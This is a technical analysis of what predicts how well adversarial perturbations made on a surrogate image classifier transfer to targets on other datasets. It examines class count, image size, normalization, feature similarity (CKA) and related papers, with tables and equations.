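Changing the source dataset is another way to test whether similarity between source and target predicts vulnerability. When Zhang and colleagues trained a generator on birds against a bird classifier, ImageNet networks lost 40% of their accuracy on average, aircraft 37%, cars and CIFAR-100 27% each, CIFAR-10 12%, STL-10 8% and SVHN 5%. The small-image datasets ranked in the same order as when ImageNet was the source. Vulnerability therefore seems to depend more on the target than on how well source and target match.

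Fine-tuning an ImageNet ResNet-50 on STL-10 would clarify the STL-10 result. If the model then lost about 60% under attack, inherited weights would be the likely cause of the difference. If it still lost about 10%, the cause would have to be the task, perhaps because it has only ten classes.

### Three predictors that cannot be separated

The bird, car and aircraft classifiers very probably started from ImageNet weights. They also take images 448 pixels wide and rescale their input with ImageNet's mean and standard deviation. The other four classifiers differ in all three ways, although their training history is uncertain, so no analysis of these seven datasets can show which difference matters. All three differences also fail as predictors for CIFAR-100, which lost more than birds, cars or aircraft did.

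A larger image gives an attacker more values to change. An image 448 pixels wide has 196 times as many as one 32 pixels wide, so by the adding-up argument a perfectly aligned perturbation's advantage over random noise is 14 times larger. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that small images produce coarser internal features, which widens the gap between them and ImageNet. But CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and SVHN have images of the same size and lost 70%, 39% and 6%, so size alone leaves nearly the whole range unexplained.

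Normalization seems a weaker candidate. The four small-image classifiers divide pixel values by 0.5, and the others divide by about 0.225, so a perturbation of 10 brightness levels reaches the first layer as a change of 0.08 in the small-image classifiers and 0.17 in the others. However, normalization scales the image's contrast by the same factor, so it doesn't change the perturbation's size relative to the image, which is what matters. A network can also learn larger weights during training to compensate for smaller inputs.

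Zhang and colleagues nevertheless propose that random normalization helps on the small-image datasets because it narrows this gap. Their results fit poorly with that explanation. With three of the four surrogates (all but DenseNet-169), random normalization lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points on birds, cars and aircraft, where there was no gap to narrow, but by only 2 to 3 points on the small-image datasets.

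Image contrast also gives the wrong prediction. SVHN was the hardest dataset to attack, even though its images have much lower contrast than ImageNet photographs, which makes the same perturbation budget larger relative to that contrast.

### Number of classes

The number of classes is a better predictor of vulnerability. All four datasets with at least 100 classes lost 58% or more, and all three with ten classes lost 39% or less. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 make the cleanest comparison because both contain small photographs of objects and animals at the same size. CIFAR-100 lost almost twice as large a share as CIFAR-10.

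A plausible reason is that, with more classes, an image is more likely to be close to another class, such as a similar species or car model, so a small perturbation is enough to change the prediction. This would also explain why STL-10 does not behave like ImageNet, since its ten classes are very different objects with wide margins between them.

The evidence that datasets with more classes are more vulnerable is limited. If the number of classes had no effect, the four datasets with the most classes would still be the four most vulnerable one time in 35, and testing half a dozen predictors on seven datasets gives a fair chance of finding one that fits. Among those four, more classes did not mean a larger loss. The number of classes is also correlated with how similar they are. To separate the two, one could merge CIFAR-100's classes into broader groups and rescore the same predictions. If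 most of the errors fell within a group, similarity between classes would explain much of the loss.

### A substitute for the missing noise baseline

Zhang and colleagues did not measure a noise baseline, but the plain multi-step attack on VGG-16's class scores can stand in for one because it transfers poorly. The table compares this attack with the feature-loss generator on each dataset. The last column shows how much more accuracy the generator removes, as a share of the accuracy remaining under the plain attack.

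| Dataset | Points lost, plain attack | Points lost, generator | Difference | Difference as a share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 26.25 | 51.80 | 25.55 | 53 |
| Aircraft | 7.35 | 63.31 | 55.96 | 66 |
| Birds | 6.70 | 54.61 | 47.91 | 59 |
| Cars | 6.90 | 54.74 | 47.84 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.15 | 36.40 | 22.25 | 28 |
| STL-10 | 3.27 | 8.14 | 4.87 | 7 |
| SVHN | 1.37 | 5.59 | 4.22 | 4 |

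The plain attack did half as much damage as the generator on CIFAR-100, but only about an eighth as much on birds, cars and aircraft. Subtracting the plain attack's damage from the generator's lowers CIFAR-100 to the level of CIFAR-10 and changes the best predictor from the number of classes to whatever birds, cars and aircraft have in common. Measuring the extra damage as a share of the accuracy left after the plain attack puts CIFAR-100 back in the vulnerable group. Because the result depends on this choice, these data can't show which predictor is better. A baseline of random noise would help, because the plain attack isn't random and may itself exploit shared features.

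### Frequency and texture as predictors

The frequency explanation predicts that an attack will harm networks most when they are sensitive to the frequencies it contains. Nobody has published the spectrum of these perturbations alongside the sensitivities of all seven targets, so the prediction is only partly testable.

Tsuzuku and Sato tested single-wave attacks on three of the datasets, using different networks. The waves fooled CIFAR-100 networks more often than CIFAR-10 networks, which matches the losses in the main table. But random noise alone put all three datasets in the right order, so general fragility would explain the match without any shared frequency. Three datasets would also fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

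Texture reliance is even harder to check. Burgert and colleagues measured it on only one of the seven datasets, STL-10, where breaking up shape reduced accuracy more than smoothing did. They found the same preference for shape on ImageNet, whose networks lost most of their accuracy to the attack, so low texture reliance may not explain the small loss on STL-10. They also fine-tuned their STL-10 network from ImageNet weights, which the attacked STL-10 network probably lacked.

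Comparing birds, cars and aircraft tests the texture explanation indirectly. If texture mattered most, birds should be the most vulnerable, since many species differ in plumage pattern, whereas aircraft types often differ in outline and proportion. Averaged over the three target networks, aircraft lost the largest share of their accuracy with every surrogate. This is only weak evidence against the texture explanation, because markings and windows may also help to identify an aircraft.

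### Forecasting a dataset left out

A stricter test is to hide each dataset in turn and forecast its loss from the other six. The simplest forecast is the average loss of those six. A forecast based on a predictor averages only the datasets on the same side of the dividing line as the hidden one. The following are the average absolute errors of these forecasts, in percentage points, for the relative losses in the main table and the corresponding losses for DenseNet-169.

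| Forecast for the hidden dataset | VGG-16 surrogate | DenseNet-169 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other six | 26 | 36 |
| Average of those with the same weights, width and normalization | 20 | 14 |
| Average of those on the same side of 100 classes | 12 | 15 |

Both predictors beat the simple average, but neither is reliably better than the other. Their errors here understate the errors to expect on unseen datasets, because the dividing lines were chosen after the results were known. For CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 as the surrogate, the class rule predicts a loss of 8%, but the actual loss was 39%.

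### Does useful transfer forecast adversarial transfer?

A more principled approach is to predict vulnerability from how useful a pretrained network's features are for the new task, since a perturbation that spoils useful features might also harm performance on that task. In *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) develop a theory of this link. They measure usefulness by freezing a source network, training a linear layer on top for the new task, and recording the remaining error.

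They use two measures of adversarial transfer from a network f₁ to a network f₂. The measure α₁ compares the damage done by a borrowed perturbation with the damage done by the target's own worst perturbation:

$$\alpha_1=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\ell\big(f_2(x),\,f_2(x+\delta_1(x))\big)}{\ell\big(f_2(x),\,f_2(x+\delta_2(x))\big)}\right]$$

δ₁(x) and δ₂(x) are the perturbations computed on f₁ and f₂ for the image x, and ℓ measures how far the output moves. If the perturbation computed on the other model moves the target's output by 3 and the target's own perturbation moves it by 10, the ratio is 0.3.

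The measure α₂ concerns direction. Let u(x) be the shift that δ₁(x) causes in the output of f₁, and v(x) the shift it causes in the output of f₂. For two randomly chosen images x and z,

$$\alpha_2^2=\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\cos(u(x),u(z))\cdot\cos(v(x),v(z))\big]$$

This is large when images whose perturbations push the surrogate's output in the same direction as each other also do so for the target's output, even if the two networks have different classes.

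Liang and colleagues use a small example to show why both measures are necessary. The target function is x², and the source function equals x² for positive x and −x² for negative x, with x between −1 and 1. Moving x away from zero changes both functions the most, so every perturbation transfers perfectly and α₁ is 1. But the outputs move in the same direction for positive x and in opposite directions for negative x, so α₂ is 0. No linear layer can turn the source into the target, so useful transfer fails even though adversarial transfer is perfect.

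The main argument has three steps. The first is a proof that the two measures, extended from the single strongest perturbation to a full set of perpendicular ones, determine how closely a linear layer on the source can reproduce the target's Jacobian, its table of rates of change. Second, if the functions are smooth enough, matching rates of change imply matching outputs, and vice versa, allowing for a small shift in the data. Third, matching the outputs of a trained target network is nearly as good as matching the true labels, with an error no larger than that network's own.

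A forecaster needs the reverse part of the middle step, which is weak. Two functions can have almost the same values while a fine ripple in one makes its slopes completely different, and adversarial perturbations depend on slopes. The theorem's upper limit on the squared mismatch in slopes reflects this with a factor of three times the number of pixel values, which is over 9,000 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Liang and colleagues say they gave up some tightness for a simpler statement, but as it stands the theorem allows excellent useful transfer alongside poor adversarial transfer.

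### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested whether adversarial transfer indicates useful transfer by training five architectures on CIFAR-10 and reusing each for STL-10. They also trained a ResNet-18 on STL-10 and tested its perturbations on the five source networks. The correlation between α₁ and the error after reuse was −0.51. The two ResNets had the highest α₁ (0.54 and 0.61) and the best accuracy after reuse (77% and 78%). The other three networks had α₁ between 0.32 and 0.35, although their accuracies ranged from 28% to 55%. α₁ therefore mostly separates the ResNets from the other networks, and the perturbations also came from a ResNet.

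Liang and colleagues trained five ResNet-18 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with different shares of animals and vehicles. They computed perturbations on each network and used them to attack another network that classified only vehicles from STL-10.

| Similarity of source to target data (%) | Accuracy after reuse (%) | α₁ | α₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.00 | 0.310 | 0.146 |
| 25 | 45.68 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
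| 50 | 59.09 | 0.338 | 0.355 |
| 75 | 71.62 | 0.337 | 0.312 |
| 100 | 81.84 | 0.358 | 0.357 |

Both kinds of transfer rise together across the five rows, with a correlation of about 0.95. Yet the paper reports a correlation of only −0.06 between α₁ and the error after reuse. The two figures probably differ because the reported one comes from finer-grained data than these five averages.

The size of the effect matters more for a forecast. Accuracy after reuse almost doubled from the least to the most similar source, while α₁ rose by only 15%. A network with no vehicles in its training data produced perturbations 87% as effective as those from a network trained only on vehicles. The experiment did not measure the α₁ of random noise, which would also be above zero, so the 87% may overstate how well perturbations transfer between unrelated classes.

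On this evidence, useful transfer predicts attack strength poorly. The experiments also compared different sources against one target, whereas the question here is which of many targets is at risk. STL-10, one of the seven datasets, allows an informal check. If it really consists of ImageNet photographs, ImageNet features should suit it extremely well, and a forecast based on useful transfer would have been for heavy losses there.

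### Same function, different features

Several other forecasts compare the internal features of the surrogate and the target. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) show why this can mislead. They describe a network as a list of features φ(x) followed by a list of weights w, so that its output is f(x) = w·φ(x). They then build another network by mixing the features with an invertible matrix Q and undoing the mixing in the weights:

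$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w,\qquad \tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

The two networks give the same output for every image, so a change to the pixels affects both outputs equally. But changing the features directly can affect the outputs differently. Suppose the first network has features (5, 2) and weights (1, 0), and the second has them in the opposite order, with features (2, 5) and weights (0, 1). Both output 5. Adding (−4, 0) to the features lowers the first network's output to 1 but leaves the second's at 5, because the second network's first feature has weight 0.

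For a perturbation δ of the features to harm both networks equally, w·(Qδ) must equal w·δ, so the features must be aligned in the directions that affect the output. If Q is a random rotation of H features, the perturbation is as likely to help the twin as to hurt it, and its average effect is zero. The effect on the twin is typically about √(2/(πH)) the size of the harm to the original network, or about 3.5% with 512 features.

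Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten ResNet-18 networks that were trained on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy and differed only in their random seed. Using between one and seven of the networks, they optimized a single perturbation for 20 images of one class to make the networks predict another chosen class. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the features at one of four layers.

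Pixel perturbations worked nearly as well on networks that were not used to compute them as on those that were. Feature perturbations worked on the networks they came from but mostly failed on the others, and using more networks or allowing larger changes did not help. Some perturbations at the earliest of the four layers transferred partially, perhaps because features there had diverged less.

That exception somewhat supports the claim that early features are more alike, but it comes from one architecture and one dataset, and the pixel changes were large. If the smallest limit, 0.25, applied to pixels normalized in the usual way for CIFAR-10, it allowed changes of roughly 13 to 16 brightness levels.

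This is consistent with the success of the feature-loss generators, which use the surrogate's features only to compute a perturbation to the pixels. The target then processes the perturbed image with its own features, so their order doesn't matter. But the result limits what comparing features can predict, because two networks can share every pixel-level weakness even when their features are unaligned. Vulnerability can also differ between networks with identical features, if the last layer of one gives a large weight to a feature that the other gives no weight.

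### Forecasts from feature similarity

The most common measure of similarity avoids part of this problem. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, does not match individual features. It feeds the same images to both networks and records, for each network, how similar its features are for every pair of images. If K and L are the two resulting tables, with their averages subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

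A score of 1 means that both networks represent the same images as similar. When the tables contain ordinary dot products, rotating or reordering a network's features doesn't change the score, so Gupta and colleagues' rotated twins would score 1. Other invertible mixings stretch some features more than others and lower the score, even though the two networks still compute the same function and every pixel perturbation still transfers. A low CKA score therefore doesn't guarantee that perturbations will fail to transfer.

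*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes using CKA to choose surrogates for security tests. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, so the paper suggests testing a model with at least one surrogate that scores above about 0.55 and at least one that scores below about 0.35, then estimating the risk from the results by regression. This is a sensible way to vary the surrogates, but the paper reports no forecasts made with it.

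*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests such a regression. It uses a decision tree, a model that makes estimates through a series of yes-or-no splits, to estimate success rates from similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. The estimates were very accurate for some individual attacks. When the tree covered several attacks together, its squared error was more than 60% lower than that of always guessing the average, but only 33% of its estimates fell within 0.01 of the true rate. Attacks could also transfer poorly between similar networks. SqueezeNet was most similar to MNasNet, another small network, but the success rate between them was among the lowest.

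Only one of these forecasts involves different kinds of image. In *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) set out to forecast success without knowing the attack or the weights of either network. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the same test images through the surrogate and the target, and keep the final list of features for each image.
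2. Compress the surrogate's lists into a simple map in which similar images lie close together.
3. Place the target's lists on the same map.
4. Find the point in either set that lies farthest from the other set, and divide that distance by the size of the map. A result near 0 means that the two sets overlap, and 1 means the least overlap.

Dale and colleagues compared ImageNet networks on three collections: objects pasted onto varied backgrounds, small pictures of clothing, and aerial scenes. For a ResNet surrogate and a MobileNet target, the distances were 0.09, 0.12 and 0.22, respectively. They then trained a new final classifier for each collection and ran one-step attacks between the networks. The correlation between overlap and attack success was 0.56, so overlap accounts for just under a third of the variation in success.

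Gupta and colleagues' twins suggest a problem with this method. It places one network's features on a map built for another, which appears to treat the first feature in each network as the same quantity. Reordering the target's features would then change the measured distance without changing how the target behaves. The correlation may reflect something simpler, such as the overall size of the features. The distance also depends on a single extreme point, so one unusual image can determine it.

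All the networks learned their features from ImageNet, and Dale and colleagues froze those features and trained only the final layers. The aerial and clothing classifiers are therefore not independent networks from new domains either. The 0.56 is also a correlation over the pairs they examined, not the accuracy of forecasts for a held-out dataset.

*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici as showing that it is rarely possible to predict reliably whether a particular perturbed image will fool an unseen target. The average fooling rate over thousands of images is easier to predict, and it is enough for most questions about domains.

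No published method seems to have predicted the loss in an image domain that its developers had held out. Testing a method this way would require several independently trained networks for each of perhaps twenty datasets, with image size and the number of classes varied separately. The test should also include two simple baselines, the target's sensitivity to random noise and the loss of an ImageNet network with the same architecture. A measure of shared features, frequencies or texture would have to predict better than both baselines to provide much evidence about why perturbations transfer.
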